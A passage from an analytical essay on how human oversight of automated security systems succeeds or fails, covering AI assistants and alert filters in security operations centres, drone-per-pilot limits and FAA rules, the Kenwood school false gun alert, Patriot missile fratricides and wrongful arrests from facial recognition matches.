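Only nine of the 87 studies used evidence from real operations, and the rest relied on public test data, simulations or other limited evidence. This makes their accuracy figures a poor guide to performance in a particular workplace, where a harmless backup or a student's experiment can look like an attack. Only one study tested its system in more than one environment.

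Some improvements may not need AI. Fieldwork by Kersten and colleagues in a working centre, which the survey summarises with related studies, found that an explicit structure for investigations and modest changes to procedures made results better and more consistent. An AI assistant that takes every analyst through the same steps may get part of its benefit from the steps themselves. A centre could find out how much by comparing the assistant with a good checklist.

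The two closest studies of how centres adopt AI both started from the work the centres already did. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, in *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, spent six months inside a company's security team and built tools with its analysts. The staff wanted help collecting records about the company's computers and finding the cause of a serious incident, two jobs that involve searching many separate databases. In both studies the tool's future users helped shape it, which probably made them more willing to use it than a bought product.

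### What carries over to a physical control room

When the fence sensor trips at the bus depot, an agent like the Companion could collect the video and work orders, add recent alarms from the same sensor and draft a message to the police. The operator would check the draft against the video and choose a response. The agent would have no access to the gates, the loudspeaker or the power supply.

The closest real test used video from patrol robots. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with six American police agencies. They and five officers listed 38 kinds of event that matter to police and that a robot's camera could detect. They then recorded 20 patrols, half by day and half by night, with actors staging the events. Their software used an AI model to find the events, place them on a timeline, summarise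 each patrol and let officers search the footage by description.

Nine public safety professionals who tried it reported less manual review and faster investigations. They were also more confident when the model's findings came with an explanation, but they worried about false alarms and privacy. These were opinions from interviews, so they do not show that officers made better decisions. That confidence may be misplaced, because language models can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, as an engineer in Thurner and colleagues' study noticed.

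A video summary is easy to check only when it reports that something happened. If the software reports a person climbing the fence at 2.40, it can attach the clip, which works like the Companion's screenshots. If it reports that nobody entered the yard all night, an operator can fully check this only by watching the whole night's video, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Operators who rely on video summaries will therefore struggle to notice what the summaries leave out.

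The depot's operator also has less time than a cyber analyst. Ten minutes may be quick for a cyber ticket, but ten minutes after the fence alarm, the figure could be at the chargers or gone. The operator could not wait for a finished report, so the agent would have to show its evidence as it found it, starting with the video.

Gathering information can also affect people directly. The Companion's searches didn't change anything or disturb anyone. At the depot, getting more information may mean sending a drone over the fence, speaking through the loudspeaker or waking the night contact. A drone sent only to look can still frighten an injured person or make an intruder run towards the high-voltage equipment. A rule that lets the agent gather evidence by itself would therefore have to distinguish searching records from actions that someone on the site would notice.

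### Do the analysts keep their jobs and their skills?

The eSentire trial, which CSIRO presents as proof that AI can support human expertise without replacing it, counted the questions volunteers asked while trying out a new tool. That is little evidence of how many analysts the company will employ once the tool is routine. If the tool saved 40 per cent of the time spent on every ticket, six analysts could do the work of ten. The software doesn't determine whether the manager would use the spare time for deeper investigations, take on more customers or cut four jobs.

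There is some evidence for the better outcome. One of the Companion's main users said that it took over boring procedural work and left more time for analysis. Many centres also have more alerts than they can handle, so they could first use the time saved to deal with those they now ignore. But managers in Thurner and colleagues' study described automation as essential, and many interviewees felt that competition left them little choice about adopting it. Zhou and colleagues present their system as a way for one operator to supervise several robots when police are short of staff, but an agency could also use it to hire fewer people.

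Beginners have the most to lose from this automation, because they learn by handling routine alerts, which are the easiest work to automate. The university's centre, which trained students as well as protecting the network, gave the Companion only to analysts with at least six months' experience, since they were more likely to notice its mistakes. Those analysts had gained their experience by working through alerts by hand. If a centre gives every newcomer an AI assistant, it may produce fewer analysts who can check the assistant's work.

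In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts that are hard to automate. Operators then get less practice but still have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. Similarly, a security analyst who no longer investigates routine alerts would still have to recognise an unusual one.

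The evidence for this loss among today's analysts still consists mostly of predictions. One analyst compared it to people losing the ability to read a paper map and predicted a generation unable to work without the models. After a few months with the Companion, one user said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That shows a habit, possibly a sensible one, but Banstola and colleagues did not test how well the analyst could still work alone.

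In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, however, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) found evidence that an assistant that explains its reasoning can teach its users. The 58 participants were better at finding fraudulent emails or network intrusions with a language model's help, and they showed signs of having learned from it when they went on to work alone. Learning during an experiment doesn't show that analysts would keep their skills through a year of accepting drafts, but a centre could test this by regularly giving its analysts old alerts to solve without help.

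### Decisions made before anyone looks

Analysts can correct a bad draft, but they can't correct a filter's mistake if they never see the alert it removed. The filter's designers have to choose how many real threats it may remove in return for a shorter queue. Ndichu and colleagues report that production systems typically aim to remove less than 2 per cent of real threats.

Suppose a centre receives a million alerts and 100 of them come from real attacks, the same proportion as in the measurement at the large organisation. A filter removes 90 per cent of all alerts, including 2 per cent of the real ones. The analysts now have about 100,000 alerts to deal with, 98 of them real, and the filter has dismissed the other two real alerts without an analyst's decision.

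This may still be a very good filter. If the analysts could examine only a third of the original million alerts and chose them at random, they would miss about 67 real ones. In practice they use shortcuts, which are also filters and often cruder ones. But software applies one setting to every alert on every shift, and the person who chose that setting may be an engineer at the supplier who has never heard about the consequences of that choice.

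Losing the two alerts could be more serious than it sounds, because a filter that judges alerts one at a time is most likely to remove those that look minor, and an attack may consist entirely of minor events. If the filter removes the unusual login, the software that groups alerts cannot connect the fraudulent email to the upload. At the depot, a filter that dismisses each visitor who looks harmless could hide one who returns every Friday in a different uniform.

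Filters also learn the mistakes of the people who train them. If tired analysts wrongly closed a certain kind of alert last year, the software may learn to remove it this year, and nobody will see the examples that could correct it. An attacker could exploit this by shaking the depot's fence every night for a month and leaving before the camera turned, which might teach the software to ignore the fence.

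Security teams can check whether the filter removes real attacks by planting realistic test attacks among the alerts, like the test images at airports, and counting how many reach an analyst. This is far more informative than having people review a random sample of the removed alerts. In the example, only two of about 900,000 removed alerts are real, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of them would have roughly a 1 in 450 chance of seeing either, and would nearly always conclude, wrongly, that the filter had removed no real attacks. However, planted attacks test the filter only on the kinds of attack that the testers thought to include.

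## How many drones or robots can one operator control?

One operator can supervise dozens of delivery drones that fly themselves, but may struggle with two that are each watching a person in danger. The limit depends on how often each machine needs attention, for how long, and whether several need it at once. Some American police pilots are now allowed to fly up to four drones each. The public evidence for this is mostly about collisions, with very little about whether a pilot can follow more than one emergency.

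### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots or drones that one operator can direct without leaving any of them waiting. Robotics researchers developed the measure in the early 2000s, mainly for ground robots. It combines neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, with interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator must then spend on it.

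Suppose the operator at the bus depot has several drones, each of which can be left alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. After dealing with drone A, the operator has 90 seconds before A needs attention again. That is enough for three more drones at 30 seconds each, and then it is A's turn. The operator can therefore direct A and three others:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 90/30 + 1 = 4

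This assumes that the operator can turn from one drone to the next instantly, already knowing what it has been doing. In 2008 the engineers Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the formula. A drone may wait because another is ahead of it, because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, or because the operator has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful. If the wait averages 15 seconds, the operator can direct one drone fewer:

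fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 90/(30 + 15) + 1 = 3

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent. The main cause of delay was operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator dealt only with exceptions, this loss of awareness cut the number by 17 per cent.

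### Why averages mislead

With four drones and no waiting time, the operator is busy every second, and this works only if the drones need help in strict rotation. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model predicts that a drone will wait 31 seconds on average with four drones and 18 seconds with three. Some waits will be much longer.

The times also change during an incident. A pilot may be able to ignore a drone for minutes while it flies to a call. Once its camera is on a man with a knife, the pilot may be unable to look away. Neglect time is then zero, and the formula gives a fan-out of one. An average over the whole shift hides this because most of the shift is quiet.

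Suppose a pilot has four drones in the air, and each needs undivided attention 5 per cent of the time. Together they need only 20 per cent of the pilot's time, but if the busy periods fall independently, two or more drones will need undivided attention at once for 1.4 per cent of the time, or about seven minutes in an eight-hour shift. The overlap would probably be longer in practice, because real incidents often coincide, as when one storm or one gunman causes several calls. An intruder at the depot could also create an overlap on purpose by having an accomplice shake the opposite fence.

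Operators can reduce the problem by sharing their drones. If two operators have four drones each, then for about 13 minutes of the shift at least one of them will have two drones needing full attention at once. If they share all eight and can hand them over instantly, there are too few operators only when three drones need full attention at once, which happens for less than three minutes.

NASA's Langley Research Center plans to use such handovers, according to the m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025), which records a meeting of regulators, researchers and companies working on how several people can share many drones. When a drone develops a problem, its operator would hand either that drone or other drones to a colleague, so that one person can concentrate on the drone in trouble. In practice, handovers take time, and the new operator has to catch up. A European official told the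 same meeting that adding a second operator had caused confusion in some operations where the roles were less clearly defined.

### Supervising up to 96 delivery drones

Supervising many drones may not overload an operator if the drones need very little help. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six pilots from the delivery company Wing on simulated flights around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot spent an hour supervising about 30 drones, and later another hour supervising an average of 76, with a maximum of 96. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and could pause deliveries. The researchers estimated the pilots' workload using body sensors and eye-tracking glasses.

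The estimated workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two hours. A computer model of the job had predicted overload in both, even though it assumed that each extra drone adds less work than the last:

workload = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

Here *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone and *n* is the number of drones. Under this formula, going from 30 drones to 90 raises the monitoring workload by only about 20 per cent, whereas in a proportional model the workload would triple.

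Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that these "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. The study had only six pilots, and finding no significant difference does not prove that there was none. Every pilot also did the busier hour second, after practising on the easier one, and Wing helped design the study.

The job was also very different from police work. The pilots mostly supervised the airspace, which does not become much harder to watch when there are more drones in it. When looking at the four displays, they spent 71 per cent of the time on the map of crewed aircraft. They did not steer the drones or watch people through the cameras, and they did not have to talk to staff on the ground.

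Even so, pilots often took some time to notice a change in the on-screen weather report. Near the end of each hour, the experimenters changed the report to conditions in which the pilots should have paused deliveries. A few pilots had still not paused them more than five minutes later.

Julie Adams, who led the research, also told the m:N Working Group that when two crewed aircraft approached at overlapping times, the pilots' workload was at its lowest, but their awareness of the situation fell. Relying on workload alone is therefore risky, because a pilot can appear comfortable while losing track of events.

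Adams also told the meeting that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. Police pilots constantly listen to emergency calls and tell officers what the camera shows. Other tasks can have a similar effect. The student drone pilots, for example, missed alerts while inspecting targets.

### One ground robot and one drone

A second machine can give the operator information that has to be reconciled with the first machine's. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied this for a company developing a search-and-rescue robot. Their 33 participants watched simulated video from a ground vehicle and from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. The vehicle made every decision in one mission, but in the other it stopped at possible obstacles and the participant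 chose whether to take over or let it continue.

Andersson and Othman analysed decisions in which the road in front of the vehicle was always clear, but in half of them the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or fallen logs blocking it. Participants took control 31.8 per cent of the time when the two views conflicted and 7.6 per cent when they agreed. The drone's outdated picture therefore led people to interrupt a vehicle that was working correctly.

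The conflict did not significantly slow their decisions, which took 3.6 seconds on average. This result is doubtful because a mistake in producing the videos meant that most of them showed the drone's picture again several seconds before the vehicle requested a decision, so participants could start deciding before the timing began.

Participants rated how responsible they felt at 3.9 out of 7 when they made the decisions and 2.9 when the vehicle did. Their mental workload was about the same in both cases. But "taking over" only meant pressing a key, and nobody had to drive. Each mission lasted about ten minutes, with no radio traffic or other work, so the thesis does not show that one person could handle both machines on a real search.

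Its most useful finding for operators of multiple drones is that several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle instead of leading it. Yet only three said they would have preferred to do without the drone's view. Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time difference between the two views, letting the operator rewind the drone's video, and marking on the map where each picture was taken.

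A police pilot who switches between drones has a related problem. The live picture might show a man standing by a car, but not that he put something in it while the pilot was watching another call. A short replay would help the pilot catch up, but the pilot could miss something new in either place while watching it.

### Four police drones per pilot

The FAA, the US air-safety regulator, normally prohibits one person from flying more than one small drone at a time. In September 2025 it allowed Las Vegas police pilots to each fly more than one, according to Player and Stoltz in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, an announcement by the drone maker Skydio. By late March 2026, DroneXL reported, the New York Power Authority and 13 police forces, including those of New York City and San Francisco, had approval for one pilot to operate up to four Skydio drones.

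Sunflower Labs, whose drones guard private sites, announced in May 2026 that the FAA would let one pilot operate six at once. The official at the m:N meeting said that in Europe a pilot typically operates four drones on delivery and inspection flights, and that some operators have reached ten.

In *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, Zoldi reports what FAA officials told an emergency services conference they look for when an agency wants to go from one drone per pilot to three. The agency must show that the change will not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that communication, situational awareness and crew coordination will hold up as the pilot's workload rises. The FAA sets the limit for each system, typically at around four drones, based on the system's automation and the mission's complexity.

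According to DroneXL, Skydio's software leaves the pilot less flying to do. The drones plan their own routes and return by themselves if the battery runs low. One map shows all of them, and one command can pause, lower or land them all if a helicopter appears. They either fly no higher than 200 feet or stay within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft are rare. These are good reasons to expect a lighter workload, but they are not measurements of how pilots perform with four drones. Skydio's announcement did not give the specific conditions of each approval.

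By the end of February 2026, Skydio's drones had automatically avoided conflicts with other aircraft more than 4,500 times without a reported failure, according to Charlton's article *Multi-Drone Operations* on the company's website. If every failure would have been reported, this record makes a failure rate above about one in 1,500 unlikely.

But the record shows how well the software works and provides little evidence about pilots flying several drones, because most of those events probably involved one pilot per drone. The Las Vegas police, the first force to receive approval, had been flying several drones per pilot for only a little over a month when Skydio advertised a webinar about it, *Episode 8*, in March 2026.

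Charlton does not treat FAA approval as proof of safety. She writes that agencies still need rules for when to use several drones, and that "the model breaks" if extra drones add work faster than the software removes it. The article quotes the lead drone pilot in Las Vegas, who calls the automation "a huge stress reliever". That is encouraging, but a less stressed pilot can still miss something, as the Wing pilots did.

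### What the proposed Part 108 rule would change

The FAA now approves most flights beyond the operator's sight through waivers. In August 2025 it proposed Part 108, a set of rules that would make them routine. The person in charge of the drones would become a "flight coordinator". According to AIN's *drone industry faces talent crunch* (2026), coordinators would give high-level commands and step in when necessary, while automation did the routine flying.

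In *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary, Nilsson (2025) explains that section 108.210(b) of the proposal would bar coordinators from managing more drones than they can handle safely, as judged by FAA-approved standards. The proposal sets no maximum number of drones per coordinator, but the safety limit has to hold in emergencies as well as in normal conditions. This is better than a limit based on average workload, because several drones are most likely to need attention at once during an emergency.

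However, the proposal would also move responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the organisation. The organisation would assign the drones and would save money with each extra one a coordinator supervised, so safety would depend heavily on how strictly the FAA applied its standards.

The proposal does limit fleet size. Under the simpler of its two kinds of authorisation, a company could fly up to 100 delivery drones at once, or up to 25 for "civic interest" work on behalf of government, DRONELIFE (2025) reported. These caps apply to the whole organisation, so they would not prevent it from assigning all 25 drones to one coordinator if it could show that one person could manage them safely. AIN expects that some operations could grow from a handful of simultaneous flights to 100 or 200, but those figures are also for a whole operation, not for each person.

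The FAA has not yet published the final rule. It sent the text to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The text was not public when the review began (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so the limit on coordinators may have changed. When the FAA invited more comments in January, it asked only about right of way and how aircraft signal their positions (FAA, *Reopening of Comment Period*), which suggests that its main remaining concern was collisions.

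### Keeping drones apart and judging people

A police drone pilot has two jobs that need very different amounts of attention. One is to keep the drones from hitting each other, other aircraft, buildings or people. The other is to judge what people on the ground are doing, such as whether a man is holding a gun or a lighter, or whether anyone still needs help.

The fan-out formula can give very different limits for flying drones and for judging the scenes they film. Suppose a highly automated drone can fly for ten minutes before it needs ten seconds of the pilot's attention. The fan-out for flying is then 600/10 + 1, or 61. Now suppose the drone is watching a man who may be armed. The pilot can look away for at most five seconds and needs 20 seconds to understand what has changed. The fan-out for judging the scene is 5/20 + 1, or 1.25, so the pilot can follow only one such scene.

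The FAA's approvals address flight safety. Its main test concerns collisions and injuries caused by drones, and its *Certificate of Waiver* for Skydio authorises flying beyond the pilot's sight and operating several drones at once. The test requires pilots to stay aware of the situation as part of the case for flying safely, but it does not appear to require evidence that a pilot can recognise a weapon in one video while following another. This is understandable, since the FAA regulates aviation, not police judgement. However, a police chief may mistake permission to fly four drones for evidence that one person can follow four emergencies.

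Police forces could instead limit how many active scenes a pilot watches. Charlton explains that pilots often use a second drone to replace one that is running low on battery. The pilot then has two drones in the air but only one scene to judge. Sending the second drone to a new call adds a second scene, yet a waiver for four drones permits both uses. A force could therefore let a pilot fly four drones but require a colleague to take over the camera whenever a second scene needs close attention.

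Researchers could test this by giving police pilots one, two and then four staged calls at once, and counting the weapons and injured people they miss and the patrols they wrongly cancel. In both Chula Vista and Santa Monica, a small detail on the video showed that a supposed handgun was something else. A pilot watching another scene could easily have missed it.

A colleague can take over the second scene only if the force has one on duty. DroneXL expects the approvals to help forces that cannot afford a pilot for every launch site, because one pilot can now run four. A force would save the most money by employing one pilot instead of four, but it would then have no other pilot to help if two calls became serious at once.

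## How does human control fail when a person is formally in charge?

People formally in charge of a machine can fail to stop its mistakes because they lack something they need, such as time or a second source of evidence. They can also make the right decision but have it go unheeded. At Kenwood High School near Baltimore in October 2025, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes. About 15 minutes later, armed police handcuffed the student who had set it off.

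| Case | Who was formally in charge | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police stop students at Kenwood High School, 2025 | School safety staff, who cancelled the alert | Communication with the officers who responded |
| Patriot battery shoots down a British Tornado, March 2003 | The battery's crew, who decided to fire | Time, and information from outside the battery |
| Patriot battery shoots down an American Hornet, April 2003 | The officers commanding the launchers | Information about what the system would do next |
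| Police arrest people after false facial recognition matches | Detectives, and the judges who sign warrants | Independent evidence |

### Kenwood, minute by minute

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a program that searches video from their existing cameras for guns. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the company's own monitoring staff review its alerts before passing any on. The district's safety staff then confirm or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they confirm it. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025).

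On 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were outside the school, eating Doritos and waiting for a lift home from football practice. At 7.04 pm, Omnilert issued an alert. The software had put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent, according to the lawsuit the students later filed, and the company's reviewers had passed the alert on. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the crisp packet alone had not triggered the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and to an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

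By 7.06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a county police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert, which was all the procedure required of them.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. At 7.17, she reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. She also sent the officer a screenshot, according to the students' complaint described in *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (Ford, 2026). It was after school hours, so the officer called the local police station. The principal told investigators that she noticed the text message announcing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that someone who zoomed in on a phone could overlook that message.

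The police responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The report was based on a program's guess about a picture, but it left out the software's uncertainty and the reviewers' decision.

The district says the first officer arrived at 7.23, while the students say six police cars had surrounded them by 7.21. According to the students' account in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four boys kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Allen said in an interview quoted in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile).

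After the search, the officers looked at the picture from the alert, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. They reached the same judgement as the safety staff, but only after using handcuffs. One officer thanked the students for not running away, saying that running "would have been a real problem".

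### The reviewers could cancel the alert but not the response

The human check at Kenwood worked, and similar checks seem to stop many false alarms in the county. The inspector general found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they sent on to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. The students' lawyers cite the investigation to argue that over 99 per cent of alerts were false, but Matthews points out that some of those alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

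Communication failed. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department, and a police representative had helped to cancel it. So somebody in the department knew that the alert was false, but the officers in the cars did not. The inspector general also warned that the schools lose control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The safety staff had the authority to cancel an alert inside Omnilert, but that did not stop a police response that began with a phone call.

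Blaming all of this on the principal's carelessness would be unfair. A principal who thinks a picture shows a gun has good reason to call the police. She also said she had tried to contact the safety staff. The district expected her to work through them, but it is unclear how well she knew this. Officials told the inspector general that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could produce no attendance records.

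Myriam Rogers, the district's superintendent, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert said that the process "functioned as intended". Both statements fairly describe events up to 7.06. But schools install gun detectors so that someone will respond to a gun, and that response can hurt a student. A review process has not controlled the critical decision if it ends with a correct entry in the software while officers with drawn guns are on their way.

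### A minute to decide

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had a much harder task than the Kenwood reviewers. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks aircraft and missiles and classifies them as friendly or hostile. In one mode the crew approves each launch, and in another the system fires unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft appeared to be heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because of a fault in its equipment.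 They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

These soldiers were in the loop and had full authority to hold fire. But all the evidence on their screen supported the same wrong conclusion, and they had almost no way to get more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct contact with their headquarters, which had a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also broad, covering missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have.

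The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real. Their training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American Hornet fighter, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the events in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because neighbouring batteries' radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the officer's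 order was the last human decision before the launch, but the officer did not mean it as permission to fire.

Besides trust in the software, the sheer number of flights helps explain the two losses. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made five million observations and the software misclassified one in a million, it would have presented friendly aircraft as threats five times. Each crew would have seen the software be right for days before it was wrong, and people are most prone to automation bias in that situation.

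### Months to decide, but no independent evidence

More time does not help if nobody uses it to look for other evidence. Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a large database of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, and people make every decision after that. A detective chooses whom to investigate, a witness may look at photographs, and a judge decides whether to issue a warrant.

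Innocent people still go to jail after false facial recognition matches. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) keeps a public list of these wrongful arrests in the United States. Kimberlee Williams is the fourteenth person on it, according to *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, published by INCLO, an international network of civil-liberties groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine as of March 2026 and describes such errors as "as much human as machine". In April 2024, the ACLU knew of at least seven. The rise could reflect more wrongful arrests, more publicity or both.

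The arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida man, in August 2024 shows how several human decisions can depend on one false match. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's. They ran grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition software, which matched them to Dillon, and a restaurant employee then picked his photograph out of a line-up. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that this was enough for a warrant. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of number-plate scans did not find his car near the crime.

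The employee's choice depended heavily on the software's match, although it looked like separate evidence. The software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so when it is wrong, it tends to return an innocent person who looks like the offender. A witness may then choose that person because of the same resemblance. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that such follow-up steps can make an unreliable match even less reliable.

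Suppose the police put 100 suspects in separate line-ups, and 50 of them are guilty. Witnesses pick 40 of the guilty suspects. If the innocent suspects don't especially resemble the offenders, witnesses might pick five of them, so 89 per cent of those picked are guilty. But if software chose the innocent suspects for their resemblance to the offenders, witnesses might pick 25 of them. The share who are guilty then falls to 62 per cent, even though the witnesses recognise real offenders just as well.

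A number-plate record or proof of where someone was that day can expose a false match because it does not depend on what the person looks like. Months passed before Dillon's arrest, so the police had time to look for such evidence, unlike the Tornado's attackers, who had a minute. The police's formal duty to have grounds for an arrest did not ensure that they found any.

### Who gets the blame?

When a partly automated system causes harm, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that an operator with little real control similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

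One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that focusing on those mistakes obscures the role of the automation, which had changed what pilots practised and understood.

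A moral crumple zone is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, because someone is blamed, but unfairly. The same nominal check can create either problem. If a guard has to approve 300 gate closures a night and one is wrongful, the security company may blame the guard, or it may excuse the guard as overworked and blame no one.

The idea only partly fits Kenwood. The principal could have ended the incident with one more call, so she had more control than the Patriot crew or the Air France pilots. But Omnilert said its process had worked, the superintendent defended the program, and the police said their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally". If all three are right, the principal is the obvious person left to blame. The school district and the police have since acknowledged problems with how people handled the cancelled alert and taken part in retraining. The students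 are suing the principal, the company, the school authorities and the police, so the court may have to decide how to divide responsibility.

### When the check is mainly a promise

A weak human check may be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He found that they generally assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. An agency may then adopt a flawed algorithm because an official has to approve its output. If the official misses the errors, the agency can blame the official for the harm. Green writes that rules meant to restrain algorithms thus "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson,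 Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

The promise of a human investigation can help get facial recognition software into use without providing much protection. Few police chiefs would defend arresting someone on a match alone, but they can defend using the software by saying that a match is only a lead and that a detective has to investigate it. If the detective then relies on a line-up that the match has already distorted, the investigation does little to catch a wrong match.

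Wilson and colleagues define humanwashing as using a phrase such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. They compare it with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Regulation can encourage humanwashing. A proposed European law on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving suppliers a reason to claim that one did.

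They also object to the loop metaphor because it combines two ideas. In a control loop, information travels from sensors to a controller, and instructions travel back to the machine. But when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person only receives information and usually does not have to act. People may therefore assume that a human in the loop controls the machine when that person only receives information about it.

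Kenwood shows how much this distinction can matter. The safety staff had control, at least inside Omnilert, where their decision cancelled the alert. The principal was only supposed to be informed, but she acted on the information, and her phone call had more effect on the police than the official decision did.

Many security systems contain something like a control loop. An operator can recall a drone, unlock a gate or cancel a timed closure, and the machine then changes what it is doing. The loop metaphor is still accurate for these systems, so Wilson and colleagues go too far when they claim that deployed decision systems contain nothing like a control loop.

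They advise looking for evidence that the person has an effect, and suspecting humanwashing if there is none. This is a good test, but the effect has to be on what happens to people. At Kenwood, anyone who examined only Omnilert's records would have found a prompt and correct human decision.

### Is the design at fault, or the idea?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures show bad design and do not discredit oversight itself. Even Wilson and colleagues believe that people and machines can work well together if designers consider what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes a difference.

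The Kenwood case strongly supports this reply. Reviewers recognised the mistake in two minutes from the same images the software had used, so the county needs a way to get their decision to the police more than it needs better judgement from them. Most of the inspector general's recommendations were of this kind, such as reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone view them in the same app.

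The reply is weaker for the Patriot. Working communications and a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado, and a clearer display of the firing mode might have saved the Hornet. But no display can give a crew more than a minute if a real missile is a minute away. Earlier detection can sometimes provide more time, but otherwise the crew has to decide with the information it already has.

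Facial recognition is the hardest case for defenders of human control. Police had time, legal authority and access to other records, and the errors became widely known after the ACLU sued Detroit's police over one of them in 2021. Yet the ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists seven arrests from February 2023 to August 2025 alone, made by or for police in cities from Reno to New York. Telling people to check a machine's output was evidently not enough. A stricter rule, such as banning warrants based only on a match and a line-up, might work better, but it would do so by limiting the detective's discretion as much as the software's role.

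If defenders of human oversight attribute every failure to bad design, no failure could show that oversight does not work. They can avoid this problem by stating in advance what the person needs and then testing whether people who have it catch enough of the machine's errors. This would also answer Green, who wants agencies to produce such evidence before they rely on human oversight. Until agencies have this evidence, they are not entitled to cite a person's presence as a reason to use a system that would be unacceptable without one.

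### Successful checks seldom make the news

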